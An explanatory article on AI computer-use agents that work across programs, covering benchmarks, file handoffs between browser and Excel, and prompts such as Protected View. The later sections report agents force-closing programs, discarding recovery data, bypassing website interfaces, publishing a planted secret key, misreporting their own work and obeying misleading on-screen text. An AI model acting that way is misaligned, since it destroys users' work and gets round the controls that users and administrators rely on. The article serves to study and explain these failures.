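# Cross-application workflows for AI computer-use agents: from browser tasks to desktop software, and where they break

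## What does an AI agent do when one task runs through several programs?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a task by operating a computer's interface, much as a person does with a mouse and keyboard, and sometimes by running commands or code. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent works out which windows to open, where to click and what to type. It stops when it judges the task finished.

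Much office work involves more than one program. For example, an agent might be asked to find last quarter's three monthly sales figures on a company website, put them in a spreadsheet, and email the spreadsheet to a colleague. This requires a browser, a spreadsheet program and a mail program. It is a cross-application workflow, meaning one task whose steps need two or more programs or web services, with information or files passing between them. The point where a file or piece of information leaves one program and enters another is a handoff. The sales request has at least two, from web page to spreadsheet and from spreadsheet to email. In the office tasks that *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) assembled around 16 occupations, Excel or Word often appeared with the mail program Thunderbird.

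### From single websites to whole desktops

Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of checking the result. The early ones covered only web tasks and included MiniWoB in 2017, WebShop in 2022, and Mind2Web and WebArena in 2023. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the gaps in such tests. Some used recorded demonstrations instead of a live computer, so an agent could lose marks for reaching the goal by a different route. Others provided a live environment but limited it to a narrow area, such as a few websites or coding. The permitted actions suited only the browser and didn't include right-clicking or Ctrl-clicking to select several items. An agent could not have attempted the sales request in these tests, because they left out two of the three programs it requires.

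OSWorld gave the agent a whole desktop. Its 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, in a simulated computer (a virtual machine) that the researchers can reset after every attempt. The installed programs include Chrome, Thunderbird and the office suite LibreOffice, and some tasks use several of them. Many tasks start midway, with files already open, because people tend to want help with work they have already started. According to the *OSWorld* project page, a corrected edition, OSWorld-Verified, followed in July 2025.

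Three benchmarks from 2026 go further into cross-application work. *WindowsWorld* has 181 office tasks across 17 Windows desktop programs, and about 78% of the tasks need more than one program. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 far longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and are spread over desktop programs and 31 purpose-built web services, such as an email inbox, a bank and a team chat. *OS-Omni*, by Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, has 300 tasks covering Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, and 12 of the tasks pass between a desktop computer and an Android phone.

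### The loop

The AI model inside an agent controls the computer only through a second program, written by the developer. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, describes this exchange. The developer's program sends the user's instruction to the model, and the model replies with a request, such as for a screenshot or a left click at a given position. The program performs that action on an isolated machine and returns the result to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting another action or the program reaches its limit on rounds. Google describes the same cycle for its Gemini models, which use each new screenshot to suggest the next action.

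One round of observing and acting is called a step, and the full record of an attempt is called a trajectory. Early in the sales task, the agent might receive a screenshot of an empty desktop and click the browser icon. The next screenshot shows a browser window, so the agent clicks the address bar and types the company's address. The one after that may show the sales page, or a cookie notice on top of it, and the agent has to choose its next action based on which one appears.

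One step can contain several actions. Claude models can return a short batch, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, which the developer's program runs in order. If one action fails, the program should skip the rest and report which ones it skipped, because later actions usually depend on earlier ones. Typed text, for example, goes into whatever the preceding click selected. *OSWorld 2.0* tested some models with one action per step and with several. Step counts from different set-ups are therefore a poor measure of how much work an agent did.

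Xie and colleagues write the loop down as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information, and Li and colleagues adopt the same form. It has five parts:

- a set of states, where a state is everything that is true of the computer at one moment;
- a set of observations, which is what reaches the agent;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the new state that follows when the agent takes an action in the current one;
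- a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the agent achieved the goal or correctly reported that nobody could.

The gap between the state and the observation causes much of the difficulty in what follows.

### What the agent sees

Most current agents work from screenshots. In the sales task, the mail program's attach button is a small patch of an image, and the agent has to give its position in pixels from the top left corner. The main alternative is the accessibility tree, a text list of on-screen controls that operating systems maintain for screen readers. In the tree, the same button is a line of text with a label. *Spider2-V* (2024), a benchmark of data-science work, describes the tree in its instructions to agents as a shortened description of the desktop's elements and the text inside them. The benchmark has four settings: screenshot, tree, both together, and a screenshot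 with numbered marks over the controls, so that an agent can give a number instead of a position.

The tree lets an agent work without reading pixels, but its quality varies by platform and program, and Shen and colleagues note that its data can be incomplete or missing. They therefore use screenshots by default, since every platform can produce them. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) does the same so that one agent can work in browsers, on desktops and on phones. Many earlier browser agents read the page's underlying structure, which desktop programs don't have.

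Screenshots often lose detail because developers shrink them before sending them to the model. Anthropic therefore provides a zoom action for reading small text. Its examples include file names in a sidebar and tab titles, which distinguish one spreadsheet from another when several are open.

### What the agent can do

An agent's basic actions are those a person performs with a mouse and keyboard. OSWorld's list includes moving the mouse, clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing text, pressing a key and pressing a combination such as Ctrl+C. It also has three special actions called WAIT, DONE and FAIL, the last for tasks the agent considers impossible. OpenAI lists nine actions for its tool, and Anthropic's tool has 17.

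None of these lists contains an action for switching programs or attaching a file, so the agent has to do these things through clicks and keystrokes, such as clicking a taskbar icon or pressing Alt+Tab. In Anthropic's tool, the typing action enters text wherever the keyboard focus is. If the mail window still has the focus when the agent types a sales figure meant for another program, the figure goes into the mail window.

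Many agents can also run commands or write code. Anthropic's documentation describes Claude as typically using a command line and a text editor alongside the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI lets developers have the model either return separate mouse and keyboard actions or write a script that operates the interface, and it recommends the script for its GPT-6 Astra model. A script can fill three spreadsheet cells in one go. It still works through the window, whereas a command can change the spreadsheet file with no window open.

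WindowsWorld restricts agents to the graphical interface, while *OSWorld 2.0* lets them combine it with terminal commands. In the runs that *OSWorld 2.0* analyzes, clicks made up 27.4% of all actions, terminal commands 24.7%, key combinations 14.0% and waiting 13.9%.

### Four ways across

Information can get from the website to the spreadsheet, and from there to the email, in four ways.

Information can move between programs as a file. If the website offers its figures as a download, the agent saves the file and opens it in the spreadsheet program, then later attaches the finished spreadsheet to the email. In *The Dawn of GUI Agent*, Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) watched an early Claude agent do the first half of this. It downloaded an online Google spreadsheet in Excel's format, took a screenshot to check that the file had arrived, and clicked on it. The file opened in Excel, the default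 program for that file type. A file keeps every figure intact, but the agent has to know its name, folder and version. In OS-Omni's phone tasks, the agent may also have to transfer the file between the phone and the desktop itself, using a desktop window that shows the phone's screen.

The clipboard is quicker for small amounts. The agent selects the three figures on the web page, presses Ctrl+C, switches to the spreadsheet, clicks a cell and presses Ctrl+V. The characters arrive unchanged. But the clipboard normally has no window, so a screenshot taken between copying and pasting does not show its contents. If the copy failed, the paste inserts whatever the agent or the user copied earlier.

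The agent can also retype the figures from memory. Hu and colleagues asked the same agent to look up gaming monitors on Amazon and record the first two names and prices in Excel. It read the search results, opened Excel and typed the entries in cell by cell instead of copying and pasting them. This works only if the model still has access to the figures after the web page has left the screen. In the design Hu and colleagues describe, the model keeps all the earlier screenshots and uses them, along with the instruction and the current screenshot, to choose each action. At every step, the Surfer 2 agent also writes down useful information from the latest screen, then its reasoning, then its next action.

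Retyping is the only route on which a digit can change, and people can make this mistake too. The illustration in Hu and colleagues' paper shows the agent entering one monitor as "180Hz", but the text gives the entry as "165hz", the number in the user's request.

The last way is a shared record that several programs or people reach through an online service. Suppose the agent puts the sales figures in an online spreadsheet and emails a colleague the link. The colleague opens the same record that the agent edited, so no file moves. *OSWorld 2.0* relies heavily on such records. In one of its tasks, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts from an email inbox, charges from a bank account and the employee's details from an earlier claim. The agent has to match the names, dates and amounts across these services. Shared records can also change without any action by the agent. During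 this task, for example, a new email can arrive that changes what the claim should contain.

### What the agent cannot see

A screenshot shows only what is visible on the screen at one moment. Once the spreadsheet fills the screen, the agent can't see the browser behind it. Its last screenshot of the sales page is from some steps earlier, and the page may have logged the user out since then.

Unsaved changes are harder to notice because the screen looks right. A spreadsheet program can keep new entries in memory, leaving the file on disk unchanged until someone saves them. If the agent types in the three figures and attaches the file to an email without saving, the colleague receives a version without them, even though the spreadsheet window shows the correct numbers and the email shows the correct file name. Shen and colleagues warn of a similar error, in which a document looks complete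 but its exported file is wrong. Their benchmark checks the files and records that exist at the end, regardless of what the screen showed along the way.

An agent that looks for a downloaded file too early may find nothing, or only part of the file, because the browser needs time to fetch it. Every list of actions includes waiting, partly for this reason. Anthropic's wait action can pause for up to 300 seconds while a program loads, but the agent has to recognize that something is still running.

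An agent can run commands to get some of the information that a screenshot of the spreadsheet doesn't show. For example, a directory listing shows whether the sales file exists and when it last changed, but gives no information about unsaved entries.

How often the agent checks the screen also matters. The early Claude agent took a screenshot only when it judged one necessary, which saved time and money. Today, when actions are batched, the agent likewise performs several between screenshots. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot after each step and assess the result. OpenAI advises developers to check the saved result before reporting success. For the sales request, that would mean opening the attachment in the sent message, because checking the spreadsheet window again would only show the same correct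 numbers.

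## What happens when an online spreadsheet is exported and opened in desktop Excel?

In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use as a public beta for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, and Hu and colleagues tried it on 20 everyday tasks. One was the Google spreadsheet download mentioned earlier, which consists almost entirely of a handoff. With the spreadsheet open in Firefox, Claude opened the File menu, went to Download and picked "Microsoft Excel (.xlsx)". Clicking the downloaded file opened it in Excel.

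A person can export an online spreadsheet and open it in desktop Excel in seconds, and Claude has also done it successfully. But several things can go wrong, and most of them still leave a normal-looking spreadsheet on the screen.

### Choosing the format

On a Mac, Google Sheets has a File menu inside the web page, and Firefox has another at the top of the screen. The save command in the Firefox menu saves the web page instead of the spreadsheet. Claude opened the Sheets menu, went to Download, and took a screenshot to check that the list of formats was visible. Without that check, an agent can click where it expects the Excel option and hit a spreadsheet cell if the list hasn't opened.

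Sometimes downloading doesn't work. Google's *Download a file* explains that a file's owner can turn off downloading, printing and copying for people who may only view or comment, and that blocking third-party cookies can stop downloads from Google Drive. The user can change the cookie setting. But if the owner has disabled downloads, an agent should stop and tell the user rather than get around that decision by reading the cells off the screen and typing them into Excel.

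Google lists six export formats for spreadsheets: Excel, OpenDocument, PDF, zipped web page, comma-separated text (CSV), and tab-separated text (TSV). A PDF chosen by mistake is easy to notice because it opens in a PDF viewer or a browser tab. A CSV file is harder to notice because it opens in Excel and looks much like an Excel workbook. CSV files have no formulas or formatting, and they hold only one sheet. In the exports that Google documents for developers, this is the first sheet. If the company in the sales example keeps each month on a separate sheet, a CSV export contains only one of the three months. The mistake is visible in the sheet tabs at the bottom of the Excel window and in the file extension, although Windows hides extensions by default.

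### Waiting for the file

The next screen depends on the browser and its settings. Firefox used to ask what to do with each file, but since version 98 it has saved files straight away and opened a small panel that lists recent downloads. The panel stays closed if several downloads are running or if the user has turned it off, so its absence doesn't mean that the download failed.

Claude took a screenshot at this point, saw the file in the list and carried on. This showed only that the download had begun, because the panel opens when a download starts, though Hu and colleagues describe the check as ensuring that the download was complete. Mozilla's *Where to find and manage downloaded files in Firefox* describes a better sign, a toolbar button that fills with color as the download proceeds. Claude's weaker check did no harm, because Firefox lets a user click on an unfinished download and opens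 the file once it is ready. An agent that opens the file from a command line doesn't have this protection, and should first check that the file's size has stopped changing.

An agent that relies on screenshots can also miss the panel altogether. Anthropic warned in 2024 that Claude sees the screen as a series of stills and can miss things that appear only briefly. If the panel opens and closes between two screenshots, an agent may conclude that nothing happened and download the spreadsheet again.

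The browser normally gives the second copy a new name. Firefox adds a number if the name is already taken, as in "base(1).txt", according to its source code. Chrome also puts a space before the number, as in "foo (1).jpg", according to *Downloads*, a note on a change to Chromium, the code behind Chrome. The numbering stops at 100, after which Chrome on a desktop asks the user for a name. Two unrelated spreadsheets can also end up in the same folder with names that differ only by a number, because Google names every new spreadsheet "Untitled spreadsheet" until someone renames it.

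Firefox's automatic numbering protects the older file, but an agent that opens the new one by typing the expected name may get last month's export, and Excel's title bar will still show the expected name. Claude avoided this problem by clicking the file in Firefox's downloads list. An agent working from the folder can compare the files' modification times. If Firefox is set to ask where to save each file, it doesn't number them automatically, so the user has to choose a new name. People replying to Socks, a user of Mozilla's support forum, warn that the new file can otherwise replace the old one.

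Firefox usually saves files to the Downloads folder, but users can choose another location. Using the "Show In Folder" command in the Downloads panel is safer than guessing the path, because it opens the right folder with the file selected. Before version 98, files that Windows or Linux users opened directly from Firefox went into a temporary folder, where people had trouble finding them again.

### Which program opens the file

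Excel opened because it was the default application for .xlsx files on that computer, not because Claude chose it. An operating system keeps a list that pairs each file type with a program, and it identifies the type mostly by the file name's extension.

On Windows 10 and 11, the list of default programs is in Settings, under Apps and then Default apps. Microsoft's *Change Default Apps in Windows* says a user can search for a file type such as .txt and pick a program for it, or look up a program to see which types it can open. On a Mac, the user selects a file in Finder, chooses Get Info, picks a program beside "Open with" and clicks Change All. Apple's *Choose an app to open a file on Mac* advises against clicking Change All if the choice should apply only to the selected file. Ubuntu's *Open files with other applications* describes a similar method, using a "Set as default" button in the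 file's Properties, which also affects every file of the same type.

Firefox also has its own settings. A user can have it open one type of file in a particular program, or open all similar files automatically after they download. With automatic opening, Excel starts without a click from the agent.

If Windows has no program for a file type, it prompts the user to choose one. According to Winaero, the Windows 11 dialog lists installed programs, links to the Microsoft Store, lets the user browse for a program file, and has "Always" and "Just once" buttons. A Mac shows an alert that offers the App Store or a choice of installed programs. Ubuntu's file manager can search online for software that handles the type.

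An agent that sees the Windows dialog should normally pick Excel and "Just once". The user asked to open one spreadsheet, and "Always" changes which app opens every file of that type from then on. Installing an app from a store is an even bigger change, so the agent should ask the user first.

The default may also be the wrong program. Windows lets people choose a default that cannot read the file's format, and opening the file then produces an error (WinBuzzer, 2022). The cause of the error may be unclear. Apple notes that when an app can't open a file, the file may be damaged or the app may not recognize it. An incomplete download can look like the wrong choice of program, so it makes sense to check the download before changing any settings.

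An agent is more likely to miss that the wrong program has opened the file if that program can read it. On a Mac without Excel, the spreadsheet may open in Apple's Numbers, and on Ubuntu it usually opens in LibreOffice Calc. Both show the right figures in a familiar grid, so the agent should check the program's name in the menu bar or title bar. If Excel is installed, the agent can right-click the file and choose Excel from the "Open With" menu without changing the default program. Excel has no Ubuntu version, so OSWorld's spreadsheet tasks use LibreOffice.

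### What reaches Excel

After Excel started, Claude took another screenshot. It expected Protected View, the read-only mode that Office uses for files from the internet, and planned to enable editing. The paper's text doesn't report whether it did so. The user wanted only to export the spreadsheet and open it locally, so the task counted as finished whether or not Claude enabled editing.

The spreadsheet opened in Excel may differ from the one online. Microsoft's *Making your spreadsheet compatible with Excel* warns that formulas from other spreadsheet programs may stop working in Excel and that formatting can disappear. Missing formatting is often easy to see, but a broken formula may not be, because of the way Google exports functions that Excel doesn't have.

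A reply in *Issue with converting Google Sheet into Excel* (2021), a thread on Microsoft's community forum, explains how this works. Google Sheets wraps the original formula in another one, with this general shape:

`=IFERROR(__xludf.DUMMYFUNCTION("original formula"), 2)`

Excel has no function called DUMMYFUNCTION, so the first part produces an error and Excel's IFERROR function returns the second part instead. Here the second part is 2, the cell's value in Google Sheets at the time of export. The cell therefore shows the same number as the online version but no longer recalculates. In the thread's example, the original formula counted matching entries in rows 13 to 105. If someone adds another matching entry in Excel, the count remains 2.

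Microsoft's *Fixing broken formulas in the Migrated Files* lists many functions that need attention after such a move, including QUERY (which selects and summarizes rows), GOOGLEFINANCE (which fetches share prices), several that import data from the web, and IMPORTRANGE (which pulls cells from another Google spreadsheet). Microsoft shows the same wrapper around IMPORTRANGE after conversion. If the sales spreadsheet collects each month's figures with IMPORTRANGE, the exported copy can show all three correctly but never update them again.

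Microsoft's process for finding and replacing such formulas is available only in Excel for the web, so an agent in desktop Excel has to look for them itself. Clicking on a total displays its formula above the grid, and searching the workbook's formulas for "DUMMYFUNCTION" finds every such formula at once. Values frozen at export may be what the user wants for a report on last quarter. But if the user plans to keep working in the file, the agent should mention these formulas before the user relies on the totals.

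Exporting also creates a separate copy of the spreadsheet. If a colleague corrects a figure online, Google saves the change automatically to the online version, but the Excel copy stays the same. Edits in Excel don't change the online version either. An agent that pauses between downloading the file and using it, for example to wait for the user's approval, should check whether the original has changed since the download.

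### Retyping instead of exporting

Amazon's search page has no export command like the one in Google Sheets, so Claude retyped the names and prices in the gaming monitor task. The user had asked for 27-inch, 165 Hz models. Claude opened Excel from the taskbar, took a screenshot to confirm that it was ready, and entered the headings "Product" and "Price" in the first row. It then filled in a row for each monitor, pressing Tab to move from name to price.

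The paper's figure lists the first monitor, an AOC model, as 180 Hz, while the text says 165 Hz. They agree on the prices, $129.99 each, and on the second monitor's name, an Acer Nitro, except for the inch mark. Since the figure reproduces Claude's commands, Claude probably typed 180Hz, and the text mistakenly used the number from the user's request. If so, the first monitor in the spreadsheet isn't a 165 Hz model. The Acer's name includes no refresh rate. Claude took the first two results, as instructed, and did not mention either point in its closing message.

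The two identical prices are worth checking. Two budget monitors can easily cost the same, but an agent that entered the first price twice would produce the same spreadsheet. In its last check, Claude used a screenshot of Excel to confirm that both products were under the right headings. This would catch a value in the wrong cell but not a misread price, because the Amazon page is no longer on the screen. The agent has to go back to that page to compare the prices.

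None of the commands listed in the paper saves the workbook, so the result may have existed only in the open window.

Typing is quick and reasonable for two products, but with two hundred, each entry is another chance to make a mistake, and an export would be far safer if the website offers one. Exporting brings the conversion problems described above, but typing transfers only the values the agent chose to copy, without any formulas.

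### Twenty tasks, sixteen successes

Hu and colleagues selected 20 tasks across 12 programs and websites and ran them on Windows and macOS. A person watched each attempt, partly for safety, and recorded success or failure based on the final state. Claude succeeded at 16 tasks: two of the three web searches, all four "workflow" tasks, six of the nine office tasks and all four video game tasks.

The workflow result is less relevant here than it sounds, because only the two tasks already described go from one program to another. A third task, adding songs to a playlist, took place entirely in Apple Music. In the fourth, the user asked Claude to install the note-taking app GoodNotes from the App Store and report its size. Claude reported 1.39 GB and started the installation, then stopped when the store required the user to authenticate. Stopping there was sensible, but the app was not yet installed,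 and the paper lists the task as a success while describing it as "not fully executed".

That leaves two successes in two attempts at switching between programs. An agent that failed half of all such tasks would still finish both about one time in four. The researchers also picked the tasks and starting points by hand to illustrate what Claude could do, and the paper reports one outcome per task. They call the work a preliminary case study, and the results of 16 out of 20 and four out of four are best read as a demonstration rather than an estimate of how often the agent would succeed on someone else's work.

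Each of the four failures happened inside a single program or website. In one, the user wanted to subscribe to Formula 1 on the Fox Sports site. Claude clicked "MORE" in the navigation menu, which opened a longer list of sports, but Formula 1 was too far down to be visible. Instead of scrolling, Claude opened the "ACCOUNT" section, where the site asked for a login, and never reached the right page. Anthropic's tool had no scroll action at the time, although Claude could press Page Down and did so successfully in Apple Music. Hu and colleagues note that jumping a page at a time breaks up the view of the content. Anthropic has since added a scroll action.

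The other three failures were in Office programs. Claude was supposed to replace the full name and phone number on a résumé, but it double-clicked the name, which selected only the surname, and it replaced only part of the phone number. In PowerPoint it applied bullet points instead of numbers, noticed, and then failed to correct them. In Excel it added up cells C6 to C15 instead of D6 to D16. In all three cases Claude misjudged the result of its work, and on the résumé it reported that both changes had gone through. The same weakness would matter after an export, because the agent's check is often the only one before the file goes to someone else.

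The model in the study is long out of date. Cua, which makes software for running computer-use agents, lists three later generations of Claude that can use a computer (3.7, 4 and 4.1), the last of which dates from August 2025.

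## What should an agent do when Protected View or another prompt stops it?

Excel on Windows often opens a downloaded spreadsheet in Protected View, the read-only mode that Claude expected to see after its export. A yellow bar above the sheet has an "Enable Editing" button. Until someone clicks it, an agent can read the sales figures but can't change them.

Clicking the button is reasonable if the user wants the file changed and the agent has just exported it from the user's own account. It is a bad idea if the file is an unexpected email attachment, because Office files can carry malware. The bar looks much the same in both cases, so the agent has to decide based on where the file came from and what the user asked for.

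### How Office decides which files to restrict

When a browser saves a download on Windows, it normally attaches a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, which records that the file came from the internet. Office checks for this label when it opens the file. Moving the file from Downloads to another folder on the same drive doesn't remove the label. The label doesn't show whether the contents are safe, so Excel restricts a harmless export from Google Sheets just as it does a stranger's workbook.

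Microsoft's *What is Protected View?* lists other triggers, including Outlook attachments from senders that company policy treats as unsafe, files in temporary internet folders, and documents in someone else's OneDrive storage. Administrators can add more folders. Desktop Office also initially restricts files it opens from certain outside cloud services, according to Microsoft's *Protected view for documents on CSPP Plus hosts*. The warning is sometimes wrong about a file's origin. Anonymous (2020), a user of Microsoft's support forum, kept getting the internet warning for files on an office's local network.

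By default, Excel opens CSV files outside Protected View, even when they come from an untrusted location. An agent could therefore edit the CSV export of the sales spreadsheet at once, but not the Excel export. That is a poor reason to choose CSV, because the format leaves out so much.

A red bar is more serious than a yellow one. It has no "Enable Editing" button, so the user has to choose "Edit Anyway" from the File menu to edit the file. A red bar can mean that Office found a problem in the file's structure. The file may be malicious, or a faulty disk or internet connection may have damaged it. Microsoft lists only the older Office formats, such as .xls, as causing these validation errors, so a fresh .xlsx export shouldn't produce one. An agent that sees a red bar should stop and report it.

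### What the agent notices

Suppose the agent clicks an empty cell, types a figure and presses Ctrl+S, all in one batch. Windows delivers every keystroke, so the developer's program reports no error and finishes the batch. But Excel ignores the typing, and the file on disk doesn't change. If the agent then emails the file to a colleague without first taking a screenshot, the colleague receives the unedited file.

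A screenshot would show the empty cell, the yellow bar, and usually the words "Protected View" in the title bar. An agent that overlooks the yellow bar may click the cell and type again, which has no effect. It may also try to print or save the workbook, but Protected View prevents both.

An agent can usually read files normally in Protected View, with some exceptions in Word. Word doesn't download missing fonts in Protected View, so it substitutes another font. If it can't find a compatible one, the text may appear as black boxes, which an agent that works from screenshots can't read. Add-ins, which are extra programs that run inside Office, may not work properly either.

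Clicking "Enable Editing" removes the read-only restriction and makes the file a trusted document, so it opens normally the next time. The user can withdraw this trust later. According to Microsoft's *Trusted documents*, some files never become trusted, including templates and files in a temporary folder, and administrators can turn the feature off. In those cases the agent may see the same message bar each time it reopens the file.

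Enabling editing doesn't unblock macros, which are small programs stored inside a document. Office blocks them separately in files from the internet, as Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes. The agent can therefore enable editing in the exported sales workbook and type in it without running any macros it contains.

Administrators can prevent users from leaving Protected View, and Microsoft tells those users to speak to their administrator. An agent should likewise report the restriction and not edit the file, even if it could do so through a command line.

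### Read, enable, ask, or arrange trust beforehand

Leaving the file in Protected View carries the least risk, and it is enough for many tasks. If the user wants only a quarterly total, the agent can read it from the screen. If the user wants to forward the file unchanged, the agent can attach it to an email without opening it. If the user needs only a few of the figures in a new workbook, the agent can type them in, though it may mistype some.

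Enabling editing makes more sense when the user wants changes in the file itself. Microsoft accepts this when the user knows the file comes from a trustworthy source and wants to edit, save or print it. The Google Sheets export qualifies. The main danger is that the agent has opened a different download with a similar name and would be trusting a file of unknown origin. The agent can avoid this by opening the file from the browser's download list.

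Attachments need more caution. Microsoft's *Protected View* warns that malicious attachments can come from trusted senders whose accounts have been compromised, and it advises checking any unexpected attachment with the sender. A malicious document can also contain text or a picture telling the reader to click "Enable Editing". OpenAI tells developers that text in a page or document can't grant permission, so an agent should disregard such a request.

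Asking the user is the best choice when the agent can't tell where a file came from, because the user may know immediately. But asking delays the task, possibly for hours if the user is away, and people who receive many requests may start approving them without reading. OpenAI advises doing as much safe work as possible first, then asking just before the risky action and explaining the risk. In the sales task, the agent could read the figures and draft the email before asking whether it may enable editing in a particular file.

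When an agent stops to ask the user a question, the question should be specific. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent filled in nine questionnaires for a student visa application, then noticed that the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000 when the program cost $18,000. It stopped before the signing step, explained the shortfall and asked for an updated certificate. The replacement had the same account number and deposit date, and the agent questioned that too.

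Some buttons grant more trust than the task requires. For a document in another person's OneDrive, Office offers "Trust Documents From This Person". Clicking it makes every later document from that OneDrive location open outside Protected View. An agent that needs to edit one file shouldn't make that choice for the user.

An administrator can also set up a trusted location, a folder whose files open without Protected View. This suits a regular unattended job that receives files from one known source. But Microsoft's *Trusted Locations for Office files* explains that files in these folders skip all other security checks too. Office enables their macros and external data connections without warning users. Microsoft recommends using trusted locations rarely, only in unusual situations and for selected users.

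The folder should therefore be one that nothing else saves to. Making the Downloads folder a trusted location would remove the checks from every file the browser saves there, including any the agent downloads by mistake. Microsoft also describes how to add a trusted location through Excel's menus, so an agent may be able to add one without an administrator. It shouldn't, because the folder would stay trusted after the task ends.

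Older automation software runs into the same prompt. In *Can't open Excel file downloaded from the internet*, ahmadov_kamal describes using UiPath, which repeats steps a person has set up, to download an Excel file and send it through Outlook. The employer required a classification such as "Internal" or "Public" on every document, so someone had to open the file, enable editing and set the label. UiPath failed with an error about an invalid index, with no mention of Protected View. The user concluded that Protected View was probably the cause and changed Office's settings to trust files from the internet, but worried that this might not be secure.

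The worry was justified, because the change affects every download and the job involved one file. Someone on the thread suggested looking for a keyboard shortcut for "Enable Editing", which would have limited the change to that file. Another person suggested sending the email without Outlook so that the restriction might not appear. That might also have bypassed the classification dialog in the company's labeling software, and with it the employer's rule. An AI agent can read the yellow bar and is less likely to get stuck there, but it can still make the change that affects every download or send the email without Outlook.

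### Downloaded files on a Mac

macOS also labels downloads, but its main check, Gatekeeper, applies to programs. When someone first opens a downloaded app, macOS checks whether a registered developer signed it and whether Apple has scanned it for known malware. It then asks for confirmation, or refuses to open an app that fails. A downloaded spreadsheet normally opens ready for editing, and Microsoft's list of programs with Protected View includes no Mac editions.

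On a Mac, an agent can usually finish the export task without seeing a security prompt. It is more likely to meet one when a task requires new software, and it may then have to hand over to the user. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the guide to letting its Codex agent operate desktop apps, states that Codex can't approve security and privacy permission prompts or authenticate as an administrator. The guide covers macOS. Codex has also been able to operate Windows programs since May 2026, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* (2026).

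### Update notices and recovery dialogs

Many interruptions have nothing to do with security. If Excel offers an update in the middle of the sales task, the agent can choose "Later" and carry on, because the user can install the update another time.

A document-recovery dialog that appears when a program restarts also blocks the agent from its file, but it may contain the only copy of work the user never saved. The agent should accept the recovery or ask the user. For any unfamiliar prompt, it helps to work out what each button would change and whether the user could undo that change.

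GPT-5.5 handled such a dialog badly in an OSWorld 2.0 task that involved making a spinning 3D logo and placing it in a LibreOffice presentation. When its attempts to control LibreOffice became unreliable, the agent force-closed the program, five times in all. This could have closed any other LibreOffice document the user had open. LibreOffice then offered to recover the presentation, but the agent clicked "Discard" and confirmed the choice when prompted.

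The main text of *OSWorld 2.0* describes the forced closures as a response to an unexpected prompt, but in the appendix's step-by-step account, the recovery dialog appears after them. So the agent caused the prompt, then discarded the recovery data to dismiss the prompt. It received a partial score of 0.75.

### How agents behave when something is in the way

*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) is a benchmark that tests how agents respond to danger on a simulated computer. In 254 of its 492 tasks, the risk comes from the surroundings, such as a pop-up, a phishing website or misleading text on the screen. In the other 238, it comes from the user's instructions. The researchers ran ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a limit of 15 steps per task.

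Yang and colleagues measured intention and completion separately. An AI model read each agent's reasoning and actions to judge whether the agent intended the risky act, while fixed rules checked whether it had completed the act. They counted an attempt as unsafe if any step was unsafe. On average, agents showed risky intent in 84.9% of attempts and completed the risky act in 59.6%. For misleading on-screen text, the figures were 89.8% and 88.9%. Agents tended to trust such text unconditionally, which is dangerous because they encounter prompts so often.

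These rates don't apply to everyday work, because the researchers filtered out tasks that rarely triggered the risk and made some of the others easier to trigger. An agent could also count as having completed the risky act if it tried to close a pop-up but missed the small "X" and hit the pop-up instead. The results do show that models of that period seldom recognized a trap, but all ten models tested are now old.

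*OSWorld 2.0* reports newer evidence from tasks that resemble ordinary work. It examines 216 trajectories, 108 each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In 30 of them, about 14%, the agent extracted hidden application state, meaning information that a program or website holds but doesn't show the user. In 72, about 33%, the agent went around the visible interface, including 23 in which it forcibly closed a program.

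Opus 4.7 went around the interface in 45 trajectories and GPT-5.5 in 27. Most of the difference comes from one subtype, changes to the computer's system-level environment, which appeared in 35 Opus trajectories and 6 GPT-5.5 trajectories. The other subtypes add up to 21 cases for Opus and 30 for GPT-5.5, although one trajectory can count under several subtypes. We therefore can't conclude from the totals that Opus 4.7 is less careful in general.

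The 33% figure also needs careful interpretation, because *OSWorld 2.0* lets agents use terminal commands, and working outside a window is often legitimate. It becomes a problem when an agent does so to get past a control that the user or the program's designer put there. In one hotel booking task, GPT-5.5 had trouble with a moving pop-up and unresponsive buttons, so it bypassed the website's interface to reach the checkout page and still received full marks.

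For some tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* separately checks for side effects such as damaged documents, leaked credentials and excessive disk use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored full marks on a machine-learning project but published a secret key, planted as a test, in an online code repository. It had seen the key earlier and treated it as an ordinary part of the code. In another task, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of free space and still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk.

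OSWorld 2.0 runs on Ubuntu, so none of its agents encountered Protected View. But an agent that forces a program to close or bypasses a website's buttons could well try to get around a locked Excel file too. Developers therefore have reason to enforce the limits in software rather than rely only on instructions to the model.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell users and developers

Anthropic's Cowork lets Claude work on the user's computer. Claude asks for permission before using each application, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. Users can block particular apps, and Anthropic blocks some by default, including investment and cryptocurrency platforms. Claude also needs the user's explicit permission to permanently delete a file.

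A user who lets Claude use Excel hasn't necessarily agreed to trust every workbook that Excel opens. Claude's actions in one app can also open another. If Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never allowed Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. The company warns that its safeguards are imperfect and that no sandbox isolates the user's applications from Claude.

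In the browser, Anthropic lets users approve a single action or always allow actions on a website. OpenAI's Codex similarly lets users approve a desktop app when asked or select "Always allow". Codex may also ask before sensitive or disruptive actions. Ongoing permission reduces interruptions, but it also covers later tasks that the user hasn't thought of.

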